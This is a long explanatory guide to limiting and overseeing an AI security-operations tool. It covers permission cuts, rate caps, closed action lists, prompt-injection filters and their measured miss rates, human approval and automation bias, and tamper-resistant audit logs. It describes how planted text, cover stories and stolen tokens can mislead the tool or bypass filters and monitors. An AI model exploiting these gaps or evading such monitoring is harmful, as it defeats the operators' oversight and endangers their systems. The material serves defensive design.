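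The model shouldn't handle tokens. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, whatever its reasoning. At Tarnbrook, the software around the model attaches the token to each request, so planted text can't make the model reveal it.

Short token lifetimes don't prevent a misled tool from doing harm, because it makes its requests with a valid token. They also don't stop an intruder who controls the tool's server, since that server can keep requesting new tokens. The administrator has to protect the system that issues the tokens and be able to block renewal quickly.

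### Rights the tool should lose

The first permissions to remove are those for running scripts and resetting credentials, because either one can be used to do most of what the other permissions allow. Removing the permission to reset credentials also stops the tool from granting roles indirectly.

The tool also loses its right to edit detection rules, though it can still draft changes for a person to apply. For the same reason, it loses any right to delete logs, change what systems record or alter its own limits. Shah and Kathrotia likewise recommend that the software around an agent keep the agent's active approvals and audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify.

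The permission to close alerts is the hardest to remove, because closing them accounts for most of the tool's usefulness. Under the new design, the tool marks 900 alerts a day as probably harmless but leaves them open. At one minute each, reviewing them would take staff 15 hours a day. The SOC can reduce this work with fixed rules that close exact duplicates and approval rules that let an analyst handle similar alerts together, but it will still lose some of the time the tool saved.

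### Five laptops an hour

Finally, the gateway limits the actor to five isolations an hour. The right limit depends on the organisation's records. If Tarnbrook's tool had never justifiably isolated more than three laptops in an hour, five would leave some room for a busy day.

The worst case depends on how the gateway counts the hour. If the count restarts at the top of each clock hour, an intruder can isolate five laptops at 12:59 and five more at 13:00. A four-hour period starting at 12:59 includes parts of five clock hours, so it allows 25 isolations. If the gateway instead counts all isolations in the previous 60 minutes, the maximum in four hours is 4 × 5 = 20.

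The changes leave Tarnbrook's tool with these permissions:

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | All alerts | All alerts (reader) |
| Read logs | Every connected source | Approved sources, with visible secrets masked (reader) |
| Read directory | Every account | Every account (reader) |
| Read mail | Every mailbox | One mailbox for reported messages (reader) |
| Close alerts | Any alert | None, but the reader can recommend closure |
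| Edit rules | Every detection rule | None, but the reader can draft changes |
| Isolate machines | 2,300 machines | Five eligible laptops an hour (actor) |
| Run scripts | 2,300 machines | None |
| Disable accounts | Every account | None, but the reader can recommend it |
| Reset credentials | Every account | None |

Under the rate limits described earlier, an intruder could have run code on all 2,300 machines in as little as 230 minutes. With the new permissions, an intruder who goes unnoticed for four hours can isolate at most 20 laptops, or 1% of the total, and can't use the tool to run any code. Analysts can reconnect the laptops afterwards.

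The number of attack paths falls from 36 to six, with five through planted text and one through a stolen token.

Cutting permissions limits the harm the tool can do to Tarnbrook, but it does much less to stop an intruder from hiding an attack from the tool. An intruder's cover story can still lead the reader to mark a real attack as harmless, and an analyst may believe that verdict. Someone who steals the reader's token can still search the approved logs.

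### Choosing from a list instead of writing commands

Tarnbrook's actor has a closed action list with one entry. A team that wants more automatic responses can use a longer list without letting the model write commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, by Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, describes a system that does this.

The model can propose six actions: blocking a network address, stopping a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user or running a prepared script. It also supplies a target, such as the address to block. A central program called the manager inserts the target into its command template for that action and operating system.

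The manager makes three checks before it sends anything. The action must be on the list. The target must be in the correct format, such as that of a network address. The finished command may use only approved programs and must not contain characters that a command line would interpret as further instructions. Software on the affected machine then runs the command. The manager also limits how many actions it sends in each cycle and waits before repeating an action for the same rule and target.

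Even an intruder with full control of the model's output could therefore only choose an action and a target. This is much more limited than writing arbitrary commands, but the intruder could still do harm. For example, the address of Tarnbrook's own mail server has the right form, so it would pass the target check. A longer list of permitted actions needs a second list, of machines and accounts that no automatic action may touch.

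Koutidis and colleagues tried the system on three staged attacks. These produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions.

| Staged attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords for remote login | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Right action and right target |
| Opening a connection back to the attacker | Stopping one process | Right action, but a wrong target that the manager's check would reject |
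| Misusing a valid account | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | An action from the list, but it would leave the account enabled |

The researchers count the second and third results as failures that the design contained, which is fair for the second. In the third, the closed list stopped the model from doing anything outside it, but the response was inadequate because an intruder with a working password can come back from another address. A closed list prevents some harmful actions, but it doesn't help when the action needed isn't on the list.

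The exercise is also a limited test of safety. The system required manual approval for every action and carried out none of the 41, so the results show what the model proposed but not how the system behaves when it acts at speed. Only one alert is described as containing planted text. The system took between 19 and 58 seconds to propose an action after an alert, which is fast enough for most responses that a person will review.

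### Why a filter can't replace the limits

The same researchers used a toolkit called NeMo Guardrails to filter the model's input and output. Before the model reads a log, the filter uses a language model to check whether the text contains an attempt to give instructions. After the model answers, the filter checks the answer for personal data and details of the company's network. Text that passes requires three model calls, one after another.

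They tested the filter on 200 malicious texts placed inside realistic log entries. 150 came from published collections of harmful requests, and the other 50 were versions disguised with tricks such as lookalike letters or encoding. They also ran the filter on 1,000 ordinary log lines to measure false alarms.

| | Model alone | Model with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts detected | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 189 of 200 (94.5%) |
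| False alarms | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Median delay per call | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

Tarnbrook gets an alert about every 86 seconds, so one 14-second call per alert would be tolerable, but 20 calls in sequence would add nearly five minutes to an investigation. When Koutidis and colleagues used a smaller model as a first screen, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%. A simple check for disguised text worked better. It caught all 50 disguised texts without calling a model, and combining it with the filter raised overall detection to 95.0% while barely changing the delay.

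A detection rate of 94.5% means that 5.5% of malicious texts get through. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.945ⁿ, or about 52% for 13 attempts.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification that understates the attacker's chances. Ten of the 11 missed texts came from one collection of 50 harmful requests that were ambiguous to the filter. Someone who used only that kind of request would get past the filter 20% of the time, and would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through in four attempts. The model may still refuse a request that passes the filter.

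The test may also understate the miss rate for the most effective attacks, because its texts were mostly requests for harmful content, whereas the cover stories and false diagnoses in the earlier experiments contained no such request. Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter that had stopped every fixed attack let 28.0% through once the attacks adapted.

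A filter is still worth having where the delay is acceptable, as is a defence like AIOpsShield that removes untrusted text altogether, but neither limits the total damage. The gateway's cap limits it to five laptops an hour, whether there are 13 attempts or 1,300.

### Setting permissions for each task

Tarnbrook's limits are the same for every alert, except that the actor can isolate only the machine that raised the alert. Researchers have built systems that generate a new set of permissions for each task. These could suit a tool with many functions, for which one fixed set would be either too broad or too restrictive.

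Many online services divide access into scopes, each of which permits a group of requests. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan an agent submits, asks the user to approve any new ones, and blocks every call outside the set. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that this added 1–6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the models' choices for tasks across several applications allowed 1.12 to 2.19 times as many kinds of request as necessary.

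They also found six commercial connections with more access than their functions required. For example, ChatGPT's connection to Gmail asked for permissions covering 50 kinds of request when 32 would have been enough. The extra ones included changing and deleting email, although the interface offered only the ability to read it.

MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions a task needs. If a task requires permission to isolate machines, MiniScope won't stop the tool from isolating the wrong one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions the assumption that every task has a single smallest set of permissions.

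Progent controls the details of each call as well. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which functions the agent may use and with what values. Ordinary software blocks any call that the rules don't allow. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, and a logic program checks whether they allow anything that the old rules didn't. Proposals that only tighten the rules take effect at once, while any expansion needs approval. So planted text might mislead the model that writes the rules, but it can't expand the agent's permissions without approval.

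Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the expansions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed permission changes were expansions, so there was little to review. Ma and colleagues found that Progent also remained effective against attacks that adapted to it. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a false summary of an alert.

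CaMeL has a stricter design and reduces usefulness more. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping comparable task performance, but later tests found a much larger drop in usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tests CaMeL on newly written attacks alongside PromptArmor, which filters text.

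| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |

The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so only rows from the same test are comparable. In both, CaMeL let the fewest attacks through and completed fewer than a third of the tasks. Without any defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded in the second test. At PromptArmor's rate of 7.5%, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine independent attempts, although PromptArmor seems to balance blocking attacks and completing tasks better than CaMeL does.

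CaMeL fails some tasks because of the model that writes its plans. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, and it completed 49. On 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted with both CaMeL and their own extended version. They expect stronger models to do better. Security rules blocked another 17 tasks under both versions.

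Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks a whole plan before any of it runs. They wrote seven rules for an imaginary SOC, such as confirming which machine an alert concerns before isolating it and getting approval before any strong action. They then altered a safe plan in seven ways, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison favours CaMeLoT by design. Still, the example shows that software can check the order of steps in a response without using a model to judge it.

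All these methods need requests with a clear structure. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent and CaMeL for agents that could type any command on a computer. They tested five models, and neither adaptation measurably reduced successful attacks. With Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed by 64–75% on three of the four models whose usefulness they measured. They caution that these results apply to their own adaptations. The adaptations probably didn't help because a rule can easily limit a request to isolate one laptop, but one typed command can do almost anything. This is another reason to take away Tarnbrook's permission to run scripts before adding finer controls.

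The wording of a task matters too. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow whatever it read. A specific request such as "Decide whether this laptop needs isolation" gives the software something definite to enforce, unlike the open-ended "Handle this alert".

None of these experiments used a commercial AI security tool, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such methods. The paper recommends measuring wrongly blocked requests, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. For a tool with one automatic action, the fixed limits already provide most of the benefit. A buyer whose tool has dozens of functions has more reason to ask the vendor for permissions that change with the task.

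### Official guidance

According to Koutidis and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to securing industrial equipment, SP 800-82r3, limits automated containment to actions that human operators have vetted, and the international standard IEC 62443 follows the same principle. Both deal with places where a wrong command could stop a machine or endanger someone. An office SOC can use the same rule, and Tarnbrook's closed list is one way to apply it.

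Nikolaou and colleagues report that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, identifies prompt injection as the most significant risk for agents. That ranking is a reason to plan for the model being misled, as is David C's argument, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An administrator still has to decide which permissions the tool can do without.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) focuses on accounts. It warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly defined roles may be able to read or change data that its owners never meant it to. A managed identity is an account whose credentials the cloud platform creates and renews, so nobody has to store a key. The advice supports the second, third and fourth steps at Tarnbrook, but even a well-managed account can have more permissions than its task needs.

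The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more when they need them. In the NIST approach, people instead decide beforehand which actions to permit. Requests for more access suit an assistant whose user is present to judge them, but a security tool may make such a request at night, because of something an intruder wrote. Tarnbrook can combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed list of permitted actions for normal work and letting only a person extend it.

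### Broad access during an incident

Under the new limits, the tool can isolate only five laptops an hour, which could be too slow in a serious attack that may require action on many machines at once. Tarnbrook can prepare for this without giving the tool broad permissions all year by using time-limited elevation, in which a person grants extra permissions that expire automatically after a fixed period.

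The SOC prepares the grant in advance. For example, the analyst on call could raise the cap from five to 50 isolations an hour for two hours. The gateway would record who approved the change and restore the normal cap when the time ran out. An intruder who controlled the tool for those two hours could isolate at most 100 laptops. The grant would not let the tool run scripts, so analysts who needed to run one would use their own accounts.

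Automatic expiry matters because checks on individual calls don't remove a permission that is no longer needed. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call and keeping permissions minimal for as long as they exist. A tool given elevated permissions for an incident could pass the check on every call for months after the incident ended.

The person also needs to set the limit without relying on the tool's description of events. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar principle to programming agents. Its software fixes an agent's maximum access before the agent reads any files or output that an attacker might have written. Helper agents can receive only part of that access. At Tarnbrook, the analyst would look at the EDR alerts directly before raising the limit.

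Waiting for an analyst to approve elevation delays the tool's response. If malicious software reached two more laptops a minute and the analyst took 15 minutes to respond, the attack would spread to another 30 laptops in that time, apart from any that the tool could save within its normal cap. Tarnbrook would also have to pay someone to be on call at night, and give that person a way to grant the permission even if the main sign-in system were down.

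An intruder who already controls the tool could also stage a noisy attack elsewhere so that an anxious analyst raises the cap. The fixed maximum and short duration of the increase limit what the intruder gains, but they don't prevent the trick.

Raising the normal cap would make Tarnbrook rely less on the analyst responding quickly, but it would also let an intruder isolate more laptops. In four unnoticed hours, an intruder could isolate 40 laptops with a cap of 10 per hour, which is double the current worst case, and 200 with a cap of 50.

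## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Tarnbrook's tool can now isolate up to five laptops an hour by itself, but it can only recommend other changes. If every recommendation waits for an analyst, the response to a real attack slows down, and a tired analyst may approve requests without reading them. Tarnbrook therefore has to choose which actions need an analyst's approval.

### Sorting actions by consequence

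Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that he decides how much to automate based on an action's consequences. A tool can act freely if the effect is small and easy to undo. It needs closer control if an action is hard to reverse, affects many systems or changes who has access to what. Some actions should be off-limits to the tool.

Official advice is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", but each organisation still has to decide which of its own actions those are. At Tarnbrook, the tool's six original permissions to make changes could be sorted like this:

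| Permission | Can staff undo it? | Systems affected | Effect on access rights | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate machines | Yes, by reconnecting them | One machine per request | None | Automatic for eligible laptops within the cap, approved for all other machines |
| Disable accounts | Yes, by enabling them again | Everything the account's owner uses | Removes access | Approved |
| Close alerts | Only if somebody notices the mistake | Any that the hidden attack reaches | None directly | Approved |
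| Edit detection rules | Yes, but attacks missed in the meantime may stay hidden | All 2,300 machines | None directly | Approved by a second person |
| Run scripts | Often not | Up to 2,300 machines | Can change almost any right | Forbidden |
| Reset credentials | Not if somebody has already used the new password | Everything the account can open | Gives access to whoever has the new password | Forbidden |

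When an analyst approves an action, it runs under the analyst's own account. The tool doesn't have permission to perform it, so an intruder with the tool's token can't skip the approval.

The tool can neither take forbidden actions nor submit them for approval, though staff can still carry them out on their own initiative. Running scripts belongs in this category because a reviewer can't easily tell what a script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of incidents with programming agents, gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script, where approval authorises any code hidden in the script.

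### Speed against error

The argument for automatic action is that attackers can do damage before an analyst responds. Blackpoint Cyber, a security vendor, claims that its AI agent contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in as little as 21 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*. The company's figures measure only speed, so a buyer should also ask how many legitimate users the agent locked out.

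The argument for waiting for approval is that a wrong response can do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) accepts that automated response can match the speed of automated attacks, but warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services. Further guidance from the Directorate (2025) adds that automated actions can get in the way of the people responding to an incident.

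Security software has caused outages this way. In April 2010, a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software treat a normal Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. Many Windows XP computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

An agent can also diagnose a problem correctly and still respond in a harmful way. Priyesh Bansal, a product leader at the AI company Cerebras Systems, told SC Media that an agent may correctly identify an anomaly without knowing what else its fix would affect. Changes to a live system usually have to be prepared with the engineers who run it.

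A simple calculation shows why some actions should wait for a person's approval and others should not. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *D* the damage prevented by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and *W* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which means *p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop wastes one hour of work, while waiting during a real attack loses nine. Immediate isolation is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 10% chance of being real. If wrongly isolating the server that handles Tarnbrook's deliveries wastes 200 hours of work and waiting during a real attack loses 50, immediate isolation is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%.

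Tarnbrook can't safely use the tool's own confidence score as *p*, because an intruder who misleads the tool can raise the score. Tarnbrook therefore shouldn't allow an action that would be very harmful if wrong just because the score is high.

### How well people review recommendations

Human approval helps only if people catch the tool's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: people follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem that the software didn't flag.

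*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best evidence on security analysts. Bono randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups and asked each to judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group worked without them. Each analyst's set included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly called harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly called malicious.

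Analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. A false "malicious" verdict made no statistically significant difference. The analysts seem to have checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts but trusted its "harmless" ones, although they had been told that about 5% of the "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

The control group wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who could see the agent's verdicts, so part of its advantage came from being more suspicious in general.

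Bono, who works at Microsoft, concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent considers harmless. That may be reasonable if the agent is accurate and nobody is trying to mislead it. At Tarnbrook, an intruder wants the tool to judge alerts harmless, so the same results support having analysts judge some of those alerts without seeing the tool's answer.

A field study suggests a similar pattern. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, gave experienced analysts at a university SOC an AI assistant that could investigate alerts but couldn't change anything. Across 108 tickets, analysts reused at least some of its text in 91% but kept its verdict in only 67%. They removed its recommended action in 34 tickets, so they weren't simply approving whatever it wrote.

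However, the study's figures imply that they changed none of its 38 "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently checked those verdicts, so all 38 may have been correct. Even so, neither study gives much reason to expect an analyst to notice when a "benign" verdict is wrong.

Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests, adds to the problem. The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

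Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a security analyst responsible for real systems might be more careful. Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97% of requests, but that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to many small ones.

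Writing rules in advance can reduce the number of approval requests, but it doesn't necessarily stop more unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Those who decided on each action as it came up allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. A SOC that puts most actions in its "approved" category could make the same mistake.

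### What the approval screen should show

Approval fails if the analyst sees only the tool's summary, because an explanation planted by an intruder can mislead the tool and also shape its summary. The analyst can then check only whether the tool's recommendation follows from that summary, and it usually will.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own, such as sending a file to an approved recipient when the agent had built that file from forbidden data.

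| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

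Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. The further gain from organising the evidence could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The evidence has to come from a source other than the agent's account of its actions. Hossain and colleagues used a separate program to record what the agent did. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used their assistant on three tickets in more than four weeks while it reported results only as text. After ordinary software began attaching screenshots of the original sources, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about two months. The screenshots let them confirm results without repeating the search.

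Suppose Tarnbrook's tool recommends disabling the account of someone in finance. The gateway, or another program that the tool can't change, should build the approval screen from these items:

| Item | Source | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action and account | The request that the system will carry out | The summary names a different account |
| The original alert | EDR system or SIEM | The tool left out or softened the main warning sign |
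| The account's owner and role | Staff directory | The action would lock out someone needed for the response |
| Log entries from a fixed search | SIEM | The tool chose only evidence that fits its conclusion |
| Log sources that returned nothing | SIEM | The conclusion rests on incomplete evidence |
| The tool's other recent requests | Gateway records | An ordinary request completes a harmful series |

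Original logs can mislead people too. If a log entry contains a statement that an administrator approved some unusual activity, the screen should mark it as text an outsider could have written. The analyst can then check the maintenance calendar or call the administrator.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a machine's advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. Tarnbrook could therefore hide the tool's verdict until the analyst has entered their own. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for account changes and a random sample of the alerts that the tool labels harmless.

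An approval should apply only to the action shown to the analyst. If the account or the action changes afterwards, the analyst has to approve it again. Requests should also expire, so that nobody approves one in the morning based on evidence from the previous night.

A second AI model can help with the review, but it shouldn't just continue the first model's conversation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that review in the same context could introduce new errors. In the paper's tests, a redesigned system reviewed conclusions separately and required stronger evidence before closing an alert, which cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. The paper still recommends human review for high-impact decisions.

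### Five hours of approvals or 75 minutes

Suppose the tool proposes 60 actions a day, not counting the 900 alerts it marks as probably harmless. At five minutes each, reviewing all 60 actions takes a person five hours. If 45 of them are isolations of eligible laptops, which the tool carries out automatically under the hourly cap, reviewing the other 15 takes 75 minutes.

The change saves three hours and 45 minutes a day, but some isolations will be wrong. Slankamenac suggests that an organisation's leaders decide which processes can tolerate automatic action, accepting that perhaps 1–2% of actions will be responses to false alarms that someone has to reverse. That figure is an illustration, not a measured rate. At that rate, Tarnbrook would wrongly disconnect three to six laptops a week.

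Analysts have to actually spend the five minutes on each review. Yan's participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, an analyst would finish all 60 reviews in eight minutes. If approvals in Tarnbrook's records took eight seconds, its analysts probably aren't checking the evidence.

The SOC can test this directly by occasionally adding a proposal it knows is wrong, which the gateway discards if somebody approves it. A reviewer who catches 20 of these in a row could still be missing up to about 14% of wrong proposals, by the same calculation as for the tool's own tests.

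### When real attacks exceed the cap

Suppose malicious software infects 30 laptops within a few minutes. The tool isolates the first five, and the other 25 go to the analyst on call. Reviewing them one at a time would take about 100 minutes, even if the tool isolated five more by itself after an hour. The analyst should be able to approve the whole group at once or raise the cap.

The gateway, not the tool, should notify the analyst as soon as the cap is reached, so that a misled tool can't suppress the message. An intruder could use up the cap by setting off alarms on five unimportant laptops before attacking others, so isolations that analysts carry out under their own accounts shouldn't count towards the cap.

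The analyst on call may temporarily raise the cap to 50. Tarnbrook could require the SOC manager's approval for a second increase on the same day, since by then somebody should have asked whether the alerts are genuine. If the first analyst doesn't answer within five minutes, the gateway should call another.

A permanent increase needs different evidence. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian agency advises expanding a tool's autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. Tarnbrook should therefore base a higher cap on months of records showing how often the tool isolated the right laptop and how often the existing cap delayed a necessary response.

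## Monitoring the tool independently and shutting it off

Tarnbrook will use its records of the tool's activity to decide whether the tool can have more freedom. If an intruder could use the tool to change those records, the records would be worthless, and the SOC might never hear about the intrusion. Tarnbrook therefore needs records and alarms that the tool can't alter, and a way to switch the tool off that works even if an intruder controls it.

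### Keeping records out of the tool's reach

When Tarnbrook's tool isolates a laptop, the tool, the gateway and the EDR system can each record the action. The tool's own record is the least reliable if the model writes it, because the model's description of what it read or why it acted can be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia avoid this problem by having the ordinary software around the model write the records. But an intruder who takes over the tool's server could change that software too, so the most useful record comes from the system that receives the request. Here that is the EDR system, which records the isolation whether the request came from a manipulated model or from an intruder with a copied token.

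The receiving systems should send copies of these records within seconds to a separate store where the tool has no account. Many storage services can also lock records until a set date, so that even an administrator can't delete them early.

Shah and Kathrotia add a hash chain, in which each record includes a short fingerprint calculated from the record before it. If somebody changes or deletes an old record, the fingerprints that follow no longer match. Someone who could rewrite the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, and the researchers say their design doesn't protect against this. Tarnbrook could make such a rewrite detectable by sending the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening.

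The people who run the tool shouldn't also run the store. Otherwise, an intruder who took over one administrator's account could misuse the tool and then destroy the evidence. Tarnbrook could have the IT staff who manage backups run the store, using accounts that nobody can reset through the company's normal sign-in system. A company with too few staff for this could pay an outside provider to run the store.

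Some detection also has to work without the tool or its model. At Tarnbrook, a fixed rule would send the most severe EDR alerts to the on-call analyst's phone and the tool at the same time. An intruder's planted cover story might lead the tool to classify the activity as routine, but the analyst would still get the alert. Reports from staff should go to a person first.

### What each record should contain

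An investigator needs to know what changed, who or what asked for the change, and what the model had read just before.

| Field | Who records it | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The receiving system | In what order did things happen? |
| Identity, token number and network address | The receiving system | Did the request come from the tool's server? |
| Exact request, target and result | The receiving system | What changed? |
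| Alert number | The gateway | What was the reason for the request? |
| Automatic, or approved by a named person | The gateway | Who made the decision? |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | The software around the model | Did an update change the tool's behaviour? |
| Text the model read, and the source of each piece | The software around the model | Did an outsider's words lead to the request? |

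Patel writes that many organisations don't record whether the AI suggested a step, a person thought of it or it was fully automatic. Information missing from logs also causes false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agents' logs through a program that checked them against security rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, partly because the program couldn't tell whether anyone had approved an action.

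The software that fetches each piece of text has to record the text's source, because an intruder who can write to a log can also write "source: EDR system" there. In the same study, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own records on 240 simulated agent runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a planted instruction or a reused approval. A log of the agent's calls to other systems detected only 16.7% of the faulty runs, while the full records detected 98.3% with no false alarms. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to detect them, so a SOC shouldn't expect 98.3% against real intruders. The figure for call logs is more informative because many organisations keep nothing else.

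The records take little storage space. They averaged 524 bytes each in that test, so if Tarnbrook's tool made 20 calls for each of its 1,000 daily alerts, it would produce about 10 megabytes of records a day. The text the model reads takes more space, but at 50 kilobytes per alert, it would still come to only 50 megabytes a day, or about 18 gigabytes a year. Because this text may contain personal data and passwords, Tarnbrook should encrypt it and let only a few investigators open it.

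### Events that should raise an alarm

Cutting its permissions makes the tool easier to monitor. When the tool could edit rules and run scripts, the SOC had to judge whether each change was reasonable. Now the tool should never do either, so a single attempt is suspicious even if the receiving system refuses it.

| Event | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The tool's identity changes a rule or adds an exception | Someone has restored a permission that the tool lost |
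| A person applies the tool's draft rule without a second approval | A misled tool may have proposed a change that hides an attack |
| An isolation has no matching alert | An intruder is using the credential directly |
| A receiving system refuses a request | The model is following planted instructions, or a thief is testing a token |
| A request comes from an unfamiliar address | Someone has copied a token |
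| The tool's identity gains a key, owner or permission | An intruder is preparing another way in |
| The reader searches a new log source | Its access has grown, or planted text has misdirected it |
| Records stop arriving | Logging has failed, or someone has switched it off |

Ordinary software can make all these comparisons without a language model. The EDR system or SIEM must have raised the matching alert before the isolation. A case that the tool opened itself doesn't count, since an intruder who can mislead the tool into isolating a laptop could probably mislead it into opening a case first.

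Alarms for activity outside working hours, which Patel suggests, wouldn't suit a tool that works all night. Watching for "a very fast, very tireless human", which SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends, wouldn't suit it either.

### Audit logs that missed an assistant's activity

The receiving system's logs may not record everything a tool does. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, could read a file without the customer's audit log recording it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that when someone asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it for that person. If the person also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the file was missing from the log.

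Korman noticed the missing entries by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, so ordinary users could have caused the same gap without meaning to. An employee who wanted to copy confidential files before leaving could also have caused it deliberately.

Korman reported the problem on July 4. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on August 17. He says the company also told him it wouldn't notify customers or issue a CVE, the public reference number for a security flaw, because the fix would reach them automatically. But a fix doesn't restore missing log entries, so customers who relied on their older logs still had a reason to know. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier.

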